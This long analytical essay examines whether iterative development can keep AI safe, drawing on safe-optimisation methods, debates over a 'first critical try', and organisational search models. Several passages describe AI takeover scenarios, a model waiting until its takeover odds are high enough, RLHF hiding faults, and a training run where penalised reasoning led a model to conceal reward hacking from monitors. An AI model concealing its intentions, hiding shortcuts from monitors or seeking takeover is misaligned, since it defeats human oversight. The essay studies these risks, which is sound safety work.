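SafeOpt also has to deal with measurement error. *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) sets out its steps, which are roughly these:

1. Use the scores measured so far to estimate a range for the score of every configuration.
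2. Certify the configurations that must be safe, using the bottom of each range in place of f.
3. Among these, find the ones that could turn out to be the best and the ones whose scores could allow the searcher to certify more.
4. Test whichever of them has the widest range, then start again.

According to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies the method to robots, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every setting tested during the whole search is safe, so the risk doesn't build up with each step. The user chooses δ in advance. The guarantee holds only if L and the other assumptions about the scores are correct.

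Unlike one-change search, SafeOpt will test a configuration that scores lower than the current one, as long as it is safe. It can therefore leave a local peak if it can certify a path through the lower ground around it, but unsafe ground can still block it. Suppose five configurations in a row, each one change from the next, score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, with h = 0.5 and L = 0.3. The searcher can certify the second from the first. The second's score is too low to certify any others, so the search ends without reaching the fifth.

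Better measurements wouldn't help, because any calculation that certified the last configuration, four changes away, would also certify everything closer, including the unsafe one in the middle. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore defines the goal as the best configuration within the largest safe set that a search can reach from its starting point. To get further, a developer would need a second starting point that someone else has shown to be safe, a theory that gives more information than L does, or a test environment where unsafe configurations do no harm.

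### When the limit is wrong

Guessing L too high can make the search so cautious that it never leaves its starting point. Guessing it too low is dangerous. If the searcher assumes 0.1 and the true figure is 0.4, it will treat all 1,350 configurations within three changes as safe, even though a single change could take the score from 0.8 to 0.4.

Experience doesn't settle how big L is, because the largest drop so far shows only that L is at least that big, and untried settings may produce larger drops. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) does without L when tuning small drones and relies instead on a statistical model's estimate of which settings are very likely to be safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular versions of SafeOpt also leave L out. The engineer then has one fewer number to guess, but the statistical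 model still has to be right about how smoothly the scores vary.

The main alternative to using L, according to *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), is to train a classifier to sort configurations into safe and unsafe. Classifiers usually learn from examples of both kinds, which is a problem if trying even one unsafe configuration would be a catastrophe.

AI developers don't know L, and for a newly trained model they can't even count the changes from the old one. SafeOpt's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to AI deployment, but developers still need a reason why the next step can't do too much damage. Sometimes they can create one. For example, if a developer limits an AI agent to spending $100, the agent can't lose $1 million of its user's money by overspending, however badly it behaves.

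A newer method, described in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024), requires each state it visits to be safe on a pessimistic estimate and adds the condition that the system can return from it. This added condition is important for AI. Publishing a model's weights fails it even if the model is harmless today, because someone may later find a way to make the model dangerous.

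### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that AI development will reach a step that nobody can test safely. *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, says that developers must align a dangerously intelligent AI on the "first critical try", because failure would kill everyone. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A companion page, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development into the period before AI could kill everyone if it tried and the period after. Developers can test their methods as much as they like in the first period, but those methods have to work in the second.

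The page compares this to putting Bob, a co-worker, in charge of a town to test whether he would make a good dictator. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still remove him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to convince a weak AI that it has a real chance to seize power. But an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that can recognise a real chance, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference could be fatal.

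Yudkowsky's 2026 essay supports the argument with the example of another spacecraft. NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked into the pipes during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had tests, earlier missions and an excellent grasp of the physics, but it couldn't reproduce 11 months in space on the ground. Yudkowsky says AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft.

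The example shows that careful testing can miss a fatal fault, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky himself says that space probes succeed more often than not. Still, a failure rate tolerable for space probes would be far too high for a step that could kill everyone.

### What makes a try critical?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that much of the idea applies to ordinary life. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because if the water were poisoned, the drinker would have no chance to learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is very unlikely. People also get hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, which worked because engineers had learned enough from less dangerous situations that were similar in the ways that mattered.

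The argument therefore also depends on the claim that developers can't learn enough about powerful AI from weaker AI. Carlsmith thinks this claim is much of what really worries people, and that it needs to be defended separately.

He also questions whether a critical try has to happen. He takes the first one to be the point at which AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to disempower all humans if it tried. This could come about in four ways:

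| How humans could lose control | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One AI takes over alone | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Several AIs take over together | Preventing them from coordinating, and relying less on some AIs to restrain others |
| Many AIs seek power separately within a short time | Preventing coordination isn't enough, so this is harder to avoid |
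| Many AIs seek power separately over a long time | Noticing and correcting each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. But the obvious way to restrain one powerful AI is to use others, and those might be able to take over together. He expects that possibility to be hard to avoid if development continues. In his analysis, the critical try depends partly on policy. For example, if one AI escapes human control, people may have recovered by the time a second escapes six months later, but probably not if the second escapes within days.

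### Can developers raise the stakes gradually?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, rejects the division into Before and After. In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and the discussion below it, Barak expects a long series of models, each a little more capable than the last and trusted with a little more. Bob would first work as an intern, then manage a team, then run a real town. If alignment were failing, people would see many failures of increasing size before one could kill everyone. But Barak says humanity may get many chances and still fail at all of them.

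Researchers at Anthropic have similar hopes. Jan Leike, who leads its alignment science team, argues that safeguards can develop step by step alongside the models, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026). Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes focusing on catching and fixing misaligned models, the way bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

On another companion page, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they suspect AI has thresholds, but that their argument doesn't need a sudden jump. However slowly AI improves, developers must still apply lessons from systems that couldn't kill everyone to systems that could. Yudkowsky gives the example of 1940, when the German army crossed into France one battalion after another, too quickly for France to rebuild its defences in between.

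One commenter on Barak's post shows how smooth progress could produce a sudden failure. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when it estimates that the chance has reached 23 per cent. For 22 days it behaves perfectly. If its developers trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it will act on day 18, and they will probably stop it and learn something. But they will have run an 18 per cent risk of losing everything, nearly as much as in the big jump described at the start of this section.

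Barak thinks such patience is unlikely. An AI would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, and it would have to care about nothing except a takeover that a later model might carry out. With many copies of many models in use, some would probably give themselves away. This is a good reason to expect warnings, though not from every dangerous system.

Even if there are warnings, the lessons from them have to apply to a system that could take over. Barak's argument gives a reason to think a complete surprise is less likely, but it doesn't establish that methods which work on weaker systems will work on that one. Another commenter observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions isn't automatically a problem. But the machine doesn't know where it is and change its behavior as a result, which an AI might do.

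A related proposal, from *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, is that the first AIs as capable as people could each build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust. Each handover to a successor carries its own risk. If each of twenty handovers has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them go well is 82 per cent, so small steps between generations help only if they make each handover very reliable.

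In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one participant describes a version of the gradual view that fits this arithmetic. Each level of capability brings some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and work on weaker systems can lower that chance substantially. The process ends after a limited number of rounds, either in a catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can manage the risk from then on. On this view there are several critical tries, and the outcome depends on how much preparation reduces the danger of each, which nobody has measured.

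### Could safety measures make the fall worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), argue that reducing the risk could backfire. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

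- A serious safety failure will happen.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures mean that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers who dislike the conclusion to say which premise is false.

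We can test this with the survival arithmetic. Suppose a failure at step 1 does one unit of damage, a failure at step 2 does two, and so on, and development ends at the first failure. A safety measure cuts the risk per step from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

| | 1% risk per step | 0.1% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure within 100 steps | 63% | 10% |
| Average damage if that failure happens | 42 | 50 |
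| Expected damage, stopping after 100 steps | 27 | 5 |
| Expected damage, never stopping | 100 | 1,000 |

If development never stops, Cappelen and colleagues are right, because failure is certain either way and the safety measure makes it ten times worse. If development stops after 100 steps, the measure still makes failure slightly worse, but so much less likely that expected damage falls by more than four-fifths. The measure is therefore worth taking if developers plan to stop at a safe point.

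The measure could still do harm if the developer responded to the lower risk by taking more steps. With about 250 steps instead of 100, expected damage would return to 27. Cappelen and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which AI that seems safe attracts more money and so becomes dangerous sooner.

Endless development needn't end in failure if the risk per step falls fast enough, as in the earlier example, where the chance of surviving any number of steps was 82 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this way. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability, and near-perfect safety demands far more precision than causing damage does. They also expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate, so that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. If these obstacles keep the risk per step above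 some fixed minimum, however small, endless development will end in failure. That is at least as good a reason to limit AI's power as to give up on safety, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

Some defenders of safety measures reply that later failures matter too. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village means that the first successful attack will be larger, but it is plainly right if the other attacks will happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but answer that an early AI disaster might change what comes later, for example by leading people to take precautions that prevent a larger one.

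This answer has some force against safeguards that hide small failures without fixing their cause. A filter that removes a model's visible errors could leave the fault in place until a stronger model has it too. But Cappelen and colleagues also describe handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber go up and give her something to grab if she slips. Strict limits on what an AI agent can access may similarly encourage a company to use a stronger model, but they also reduce the damage that model can do when it fails.

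## What if the checks miss the danger?

One-change search, long jumps and SafeOpt all need to measure how good a configuration is, and the measurement can go wrong in three ways. Random error makes repeated measurements of the same configuration scatter around its true score. Delay means harm appears only after the developer has moved on to later steps. Systematic error pushes the measurements in the same direction every time, for example because reviewers can't see a certain kind of fault. Random error is usually the least serious, and on a rugged landscape it can help.

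### How a noisy test can free a search

Knudsen and Levinthal's *Two Faces of Search* (2007) points out that formal models of learning had largely ignored how imperfectly people judge their options, and it models organisations made up of such people. Levinthal's *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) cites this work for an unexpected benefit of imperfect judgement: an organisation that applies a single criterion noisily can keep more variety than one that applies it exactly. On a rugged landscape, the same noise can get a search off a local peak, because a searcher who mistakes a slightly worse configuration for a better one may find a way up from there.

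The chatbot company from the first section needed both a strict filter and a verification scheme. Suppose its service scores 0.60 with neither, 0.55 with verification alone, 0.30 with the filter alone and 0.80 with both. The company starts with neither. It repeatedly picks one of the two at random, tests switching it on or off, and keeps the change if the test shows a gain. If the test is exact, the company never adopts either one, because each lowers the score on its own.

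Suppose each test measures the difference in score with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. Verification alone lowers the score by only 0.05, so the test wrongly shows a gain 31 per cent of the time. Once the company has adopted verification, adding the filter raises the score by 0.25, and the test detects this gain 99 per cent of the time. On average, the company reaches the best configuration after about 13 tests. It rarely leaves, because it would have to mistake a loss of at least 0.25 for a gain. In the long run, it spends 98 per cent of its time there.

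The noise helps because it lets the company accept small losses but seldom large ones. If the noise's standard deviation were 1.0 instead of 0.1, the company would spend only 35 per cent of its time at the best configuration, not much more than the 25 per cent it would get by choosing at random. More accurate tests can also hurt. Averaging 25 tests of each change would cut the standard deviation to 0.02, and the company would then adopt verification in fewer than one trial in a hundred.

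Developers still have good reason to test carefully. A developer with accurate tests can accept small losses on purpose, as some of Marengo's simulated searchers did, and still reject large ones. Noisy tests also let a disastrous change through occasionally. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a loss of 0.3 will look like a gain in about one test in 740. If a developer tested 100 changes that bad, and adopting any of them was irreversible, it would have a 13 per cent chance of ruin.

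How an organisation combines its members' judgements affects which errors it makes. If two reviewers test each change separately and both must see a gain, the chance of adopting verification falls from 31 to 10 per cent, while the chance of accepting the change that loses 0.3 falls to about one in 550,000. If one favourable result is enough, verification passes 52 per cent of the time, but the bad change passes twice as often as with one reviewer. These figures assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes, so they don't hold if both rely on the same faulty test, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing.

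### Harm that arrives late

Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, which a short test could confirm. The damage to people's brains took much longer to appear. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth observes that a laboratory test wouldn't have revealed the problem. That would have taken a large-scale test lasting decades, which the world in effect ran by using the petrol.

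When benefits come early and harm comes late, a series of sensible decisions can do a lot of damage. Suppose each change adds 5 points to the score at once but subtracts 1 point every month afterwards. A developer who makes one such change a month, and judges it a month later, sees a gain of 4 points every time. The total effect peaks at 10 points after four and five months, returns to zero after nine, and reaches −18 after twelve. It will then keep falling by 12 points a month even if the developer makes no more changes.

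Once the developer notices the danger, it also has to work out which of the changes is responsible. If the choices are interdependent, undoing that change may not restore the old score, because the developer chose later settings to suit it.

*Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* describes a similar problem in business. Firms are often advised to make many small investments in uncertain technologies and continue only with those that turn out well, but Levinthal argues that early results rarely show which those are. A new project typically meets some of its targets and misses others. Its failure so far can't prove that a later version would fail too, so there is nearly always an argument for another attempt. Similarly, the developers of a safety method that removes half of a problem could reasonably see this as progress, even if the method will never remove the rest.

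One remedy is to test away from the public. The book's example is wind tunnels, which let engineers learn how an aircraft will behave without risking a pilot. But a wind tunnel works because engineers know which forces matter and can reproduce them. Developers can't do the same for a social harm that takes ten years to build up, unless they find an early sign of it.

### Climbing the wrong score

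Wentworth illustrates systematic error with the example of a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon learn to make the software fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers still have the same problems, and they probably get more over time because nobody sees the new ones.

Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same effect. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they like more common. This fixes some faults, but it also favours faults that the raters overlook. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to position itself in front of a ball in a way that made it look to a human observer as if it had grasped the ball. This happened because training reinforced whatever looked right, not because the hand had a plan to deceive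 anyone.

Measured safety can rise while true safety falls. Suppose, for example, that a model has 100 faults, all visible to reviewers. Each round of training removes 20 of them from view, fixing some and hiding the rest. The easy faults are fixed first, so the share of those 20 that are hidden rises from 10 per cent in the first round to 30, 50, 70 and finally 90 per cent. A visible fault does one point of harm because users can work around it, while a hidden fault does three. The measured score is 200 minus the harm from visible faults, and the true score also subtracts the harm from hidden ones.

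| Rounds of training | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 2 | 120 | 114 |
| 2 | 60 | 8 | 140 | 116 |
| 3 | 40 | 18 | 160 | 106 |
| 4 | 20 | 32 | 180 | 84 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 200 | 50 |

The first two rounds make the system safer. The next three make it less safe, but the measured score rises by 20 points every time. The developer ends with a perfect measured score and a true score at half its starting value.

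More generally, if hiding a fault makes it r times as harmful, a round of training helps only when it hides fewer than one in r of the faults it removes from view. Here r is 3, so training helps only when it hides fewer than a third of them.

Systematic error could also move a search off a true local peak, but only by luck, and the search would then settle wherever the measured score is highest. With random error, a searcher who has moved to a bad configuration will probably measure it correctly next time and leave, whereas systematic error makes the next measurement wrong in the same way.

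Repeating a test therefore helps only with random error. For example, if a developer tries twenty changes that have no effect, and the test has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best change will appear to add about 0.19 on average. Testing it again will usually expose the mistake. But in the example with the two scores, a hundred more reviewers wouldn't help if they all overlooked the same faults.

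A different kind of measurement might help. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* argues that organisations think too much about varying their ideas and too little about varying how they judge them. It also cites simulations by Ethiraj and Levinthal in which organisations that switched between simplified goals learned better than those with one fixed goal, even when the fixed goal covered everything that mattered. Several incomplete measures can therefore be useful, as long as the developer doesn't optimise any of them for too long.

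Two separate reviews can also give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. If each finds 20 faults and 10 of these are the same, each review seems to catch about half of all faults. The total is then about 40, and the reviews have found 30 between them, so about 10 were missed. But if some faults are hard to find in either review, the true total is higher.

### Questions nobody thinks to ask

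Sometimes a developer misses a danger because nobody thought to look for it. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that someone could build in a garage. The design works and the inventor publishes it. Only later does somebody realise that it is easy to turn into a bomb. The AI would have confirmed this if asked, but testing the generator as a source of electricity would not have prompted anyone to ask.

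Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives a real example. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This works less well if a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at such control, but nobody knew that at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

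Developers could ask an AI what to look for, but they may be unable to check its answer. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser warns that the powder will explode. Another insists that the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and to test the powder, he would have to follow instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust. Hiring an expert has the same problem, because people who know little about a subject are bad at telling good experts from bad ones.

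This argument is strongest when a test is as dangerous as the thing it tests. But people can often check an answer much more easily than they could have found it. For example, once someone has suggested that a generator might make a bomb, a physicist can examine this without building one.

Wentworth's last worry is that people may not know how to measure what they want. He quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether he should. Trial and error works for persuasion because a campaign can count votes, but helping Bob decide also requires some understanding of what makes a decision good for him. A police force can reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. OpenAI has already met a mild version of this problem, when it withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o too flattering.

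Christiano expects people to notice such problems at first and correct the measures. But he fears that the systems will eventually become too complicated for anyone to correct in this way, and that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

### Does iteration work by degrees?

Wentworth concludes from these failures that people who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on the cases where iterative design fails, because if it can solve alignment, humanity will probably survive anyway. To the objection that companies hide problems all the time without killing everyone, he replies that twentieth-century organisations lacked the power to kill everyone.

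In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this a false dichotomy. Ngo prefers to think of iteration as working more or less well, with some threshold above which people survive. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. It might raise safety past the threshold, or it might stop helping before then. Ngo thinks it will probably help if developers don't overuse it.

The table of two scores fits this description. If the minimum acceptable true score is 110, a developer who stops after one or two rounds succeeds, and one who continues fails. If the minimum is 120, this kind of training can't reach it. The developer sees only the measured score and can't tell from it when to stop.

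Wentworth answers that companies will do the useful part of RLHF whether or not safety researchers work on it. Customers complain about visible faults, engineers record them, and training them away is one of the few easy fixes. Extra research on RLHF would therefore matter only if commercial work fell just short of making AI safe and the research made up the difference, which he thinks very unlikely. Ngo replies that the problem could have many intermediate degrees of difficulty. RLHF might succeed only because of years of earlier research, or it might fail in ways that lead researchers to something better.

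This part of the dispute is mostly about how researchers should spend their time. Even if Wentworth is right that companies will fix visible faults without help, those fixes may still make AI safer, which is what matters for iterative deployment. He also puts the probability that relying on iteration will fail to align AGI close to 1. His examples are good evidence that checks can fail in several ways, but they don't support that much confidence. Ngo points out that Christiano, whose argument Wentworth relies on most, thinks the problem is much less decisive.

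### The penalty that hid the shortcuts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a measured example of training that hides a problem, in a passage that Cheng quotes. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn high marks without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training run, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and didn't contribute to any model Google released.

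During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

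If the number of shortcuts grew by 26 per cent, as the signs of them did, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The number mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth, much less than the drop in the associated words. Someone who monitored only those words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

This is good evidence for Wentworth's main worry, although it comes from one small run and Google may not have detected every shortcut. It also supports iteration, because Google found the problem by comparing two measures, and the comparison run pointed to the cause. A developer who leaves the reasoning out of training can keep using it to check everything else.

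*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is real progress if the tests examine what the models did. But if they rely on what the models wrote about it, then given Google's result, fewer detected cases could also mean that the models mention cheating less often.

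### Learning from failures that tests missed

In July 2026 OpenAI described its first use of a model built to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. The company gave the model to a limited number of staff and monitored it. It took unwanted actions of a kind that the existing tests, designed for shorter tasks, hadn't covered, and OpenAI paused access.

Staff then turned the failures into new tests. They also found that OpenAI's models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so they trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor examined the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence could be unacceptable even if each action in it looked acceptable. If the monitor detected a problem, it could pause the work and alert the user. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards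 caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged that all the ones they missed were of low severity.

This is close to iterative deployment at its best. Like a manufacturer trying a new process in one plant, OpenAI learned from real work while it could still stop. It restored only limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious cases of the model getting around the safeguards. This approach depended on people noticing the failures quickly, which they could do because the unwanted actions left visible traces.

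The evidence for the repair is weaker than the evidence for the pause. OpenAI tested the new safeguards on situations like those that had inspired them, and safeguards usually do better on known failures than on new ones. The replays also couldn't reproduce each situation exactly, so the model might have behaved differently even without the new safeguards. The old tests had missed a new kind of failure, so the quiet weeks after access resumed are reassuring only to the extent that the new monitor would have caught another.

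## What if conditions change during the search?

Even an accurate score can go out of date. The chatbot company from the first section might verify researchers by checking scanned letters from their universities. This works until a stronger AI model can forge the letters convincingly. The service then becomes less safe, even though the company hasn't changed it.

In the NK model, a change in conditions puts new numbers in some of the contribution tables. The effect is easiest to work out for K = 0, where a choice contributes 0.67 on average if the developer has tested it under current conditions and 0.50 if not. If the developer tests t randomly chosen choices a month and r random tables change, the average score settles near

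0.50 + 0.17 × t/(t + r)

At that level, tested choices go out of date as fast as the developer updates them. The score is 0.65 with ten tests for every changed table, 0.58 with one test for every changed table, and 0.53 with one test for every four. A developer who tests too slowly never gets near the top, even though this landscape has only one peak and the tests are exact.

### Which organisations survive a change?

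Interdependence makes keeping up harder. Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, used the NK model to study populations of organisations that adapt while competition removes the weaker ones. *Interactions between dynamic team composition and coordination* (2024) explains that the N choices represent the elements of an organisation's design, and that the organisation's score determines how likely it is to survive. *Decision Making on Fitness Landscapes* (2016) says that in such models, organisations start at different points, and those with higher scores last longer and multiply more until only those at local peaks remain.

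Levinthal found that an organisation's form at its founding has a lasting effect when the landscape has several peaks, because the starting point influences which peak the organisation reaches. With twenty choices and K = 19, a search makes so few improvements that it typically leaves at least sixteen choices as the founders set them.

When the environment changed, organisations with loosely coupled elements could keep up by adapting locally, but tightly coupled ones often failed. The survival of tightly coupled organisations was strongly associated with a successful "reorientation", meaning a large change of form.

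The NK model suggests why. If a change in conditions replaces one of the twenty tables and K = 0, the new best configuration differs from the old one in at most one choice. If K = 19, the new table changes the score of every configuration, so any of the million could become the best. Two random configurations differ in ten choices on average. An organisation that had the best configuration may therefore have to change half its choices to reach the new one, and there may be no path there on which every step improves its score.

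A fall in the score also makes a long jump more likely to help. On this landscape, more than one in five random configurations beat a score of 0.55, while one in 45 beats 0.63.

Still, Levinthal's result concerns successful reorientations, and an organisation that makes a bad jump may not survive it. Levinthal and Posen cite a study of American car makers by Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, who found that changes requiring new structures and routines raised the risk of failure, while changes that built on existing structures did not. They also cite Sorenson's study of computer workstation makers, which fits the simulation less well. Sorenson found that interdependence in producing different components raised firms' death rate except in fast-changing markets, where Levinthal's result would suggest it does the most harm.

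If an AI developer's safeguards are tightly coupled, a stronger model may require it to redesign them together.

### Fast search or broad search?

Siggelkow and Rivkin (2005), in *Speed and Search*, simulated firms with several departments and varied the turbulence and complexity of their environments. Firms in turbulent environments had to improve quickly, while firms in complex ones had to search broadly. These needs conflict when an environment is both turbulent and complex, because a broad search takes time. Denrell (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, explains that speed matters because a long search for a better option is unlikely to be worthwhile if that option won't stay better for long.

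For example, a quick search might take one month and reach a score of 0.63, while a broad one takes six months and reaches 0.70. If both searches score 0.50 until they finish, the broad search gives a higher average score only if conditions stay the same for more than about 15 months.

But an average is the wrong measure if safety requires a minimum score. With a minimum of 0.70, the quick search never succeeds, and the broad one succeeds only if conditions last longer than six months. If conditions change every three months, the developer has to find a faster way to search broadly or slow the changes.

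### When one party's move changes another's score

*Decision Making on Fitness Landscapes* objects that a model of a whole system should generate its own shocks instead of bringing them in from outside. Many changes in AI come from within the system, such as when attackers adapt to a new safeguard or a company responds to a rival's release.

*Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos* (Kauffman and Johnsen, 1991) had already extended the NK model in this way. In its example, once a frog evolves a sticky tongue, a fly would benefit from slippery feet. Each species has N traits and its own landscape. The contribution of each trait depends on K other traits in the same species and C traits in the other species. The species take turns trying one random change, and each keeps its change if its own score rises, whatever happens to the other's score.

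Each change in one species replaces, on average, C of the other's N contributions with new random numbers. With N = 24 traits and C = 1, a species that scores 0.65 falls to about 0.64 on average after its partner changes. With C = 20, it falls to about 0.53.

Two species stop changing if both reach local peaks at the same time. Kauffman and Johnsen compare this to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where no player can gain by changing alone. They found that the dividing line for pairs of species was roughly K = C. Pairs settled quickly when K was greater than C but took very long when K was less than C, and strongly coupled species had lower scores in the meantime.

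Local peaks can be useful because a species that stops at one no longer disturbs its partner. With C = 20, a species in an unsettled pair did better when its own K was high, and also when its partner's K was high. With C = 1, a low K was better. Larger jumps, which change several traits at once, were of limited use. With C = 1, changing two or four traits worked best, and the best number generally fell as C rose.

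In a run with eight species, all change stopped after about 1,600 rounds. Before that, quiet periods grew longer, but a change by one species sometimes set off a burst of changes in many others, so a quiet period didn't prove that the system had settled.

Attackers are harder to adapt to than the other species in the simulation, whose changes have random effects, because attackers deliberately look for changes that make a safeguard fail. In the model's terms, a developer can lower C by choosing safeguards that depend less on what attackers do. For example, a filter that recognises known attack phrases needs an update whenever someone invents a new phrase, but a limit on which files an AI agent can open works however an attacker words the request, provided the attacker can't change the limit.

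### Can checks keep up with new models?

Nearly three years passed between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. These steps were smaller, which generally makes each one easier to check. But a six-month study of GPT-5 that began on its release day would have ended after at least two newer versions were in use.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a 2025 paper by the research group METR, found that the length of software task the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, the best models can handle tasks about 5 per cent longer by the end of a two-week check, and about 80 per cent longer by the end of a six-month one. If a harm takes two years to appear, they can handle tasks eleven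 times as long by then. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean proportionally greater danger, but the results of a slow check will come from a much weaker model than the one they are used to make decisions about.

Competition makes it harder for developers to spend time on slow checks. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine GPT-4, but some had only days with OpenAI's newer models. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made its checks more efficient, which is a fair answer only for dangers that already have a test.

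A race adds risk when companies cut testing to avoid falling behind. In a simple example, two companies each have a new model with an 8 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault, and each month of testing halves the remaining chance. If both test for three months, the chance that at least one releases a faulty model is about 2 per cent. If both test for only one month, it is about 8 per cent. The public then faces about four times the risk, and neither company gains a lead because both have saved the same two months.

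### Why it gets harder to go back

A developer that hosts its model can usually restore an earlier version quickly, but users may depend on the current one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. In August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. People had been using GPT-4o for 15 months by then, and many protested, some because they were attached to its personality. OpenAI soon restored it for paying users. Both removals were technically easy, but far more people had come to rely on GPT-4o than on the short-lived update.

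Businesses come to depend on a model in other ways. They write instructions that suit it, learn to catch its usual mistakes and reassign the staff who used to do its work. Levinthal and Posen review research on an organisation's "core" elements, those that many other elements depend on. Even a small change to one can set off a cascade of further changes. If a company has built its customer service around a model, withdrawing the model may set off such a cascade.

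Delay can therefore lead a developer to keep a mistake that it would have reversed earlier. Suppose a fault does 5 units of harm a month. Withdrawing the model would at first do its users 1 unit of harm a month, but this figure grows by 20 per cent with each month of delay as they come to rely on the model. After nine months, withdrawal does more harm than the fault. A developer who compared only these harms would withdraw the model if it found the fault in month six, but keep it if it found the same fault in month twelve. If the fault's harm also grew by 20 per cent a month, withdrawal would remain worthwhile. The problem is worst when a model is useful to many people and its fault harms a steady number of others.

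Going back to an old configuration also may not restore its old score. Attackers may have since learned how to defeat the old safeguards, so the developer needs to recheck a version that was safe last year before relying on it.

### Running out of rounds

Iteration might solve the safety problem eventually but not soon enough. A sudden leap in AI would leave developers no rounds of trial and correction, and even gradual progress might leave too few. Each stronger model also changes the problem, so some of the work from earlier rounds may no longer apply.

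In an illustrative case, developers have two years before a serious error becomes irreversible, and each round of release, study and correction takes three months, so they have time for eight rounds. If they test one of twenty choices in each round and K = 0, their average score rises from 0.50 to 0.57. Reaching 0.67 would take twenty rounds, or five years. Every step works, but they complete only two-fifths of the improvement in time. Testing several choices per round would help, as long as the developers could still tell which change caused which effect.

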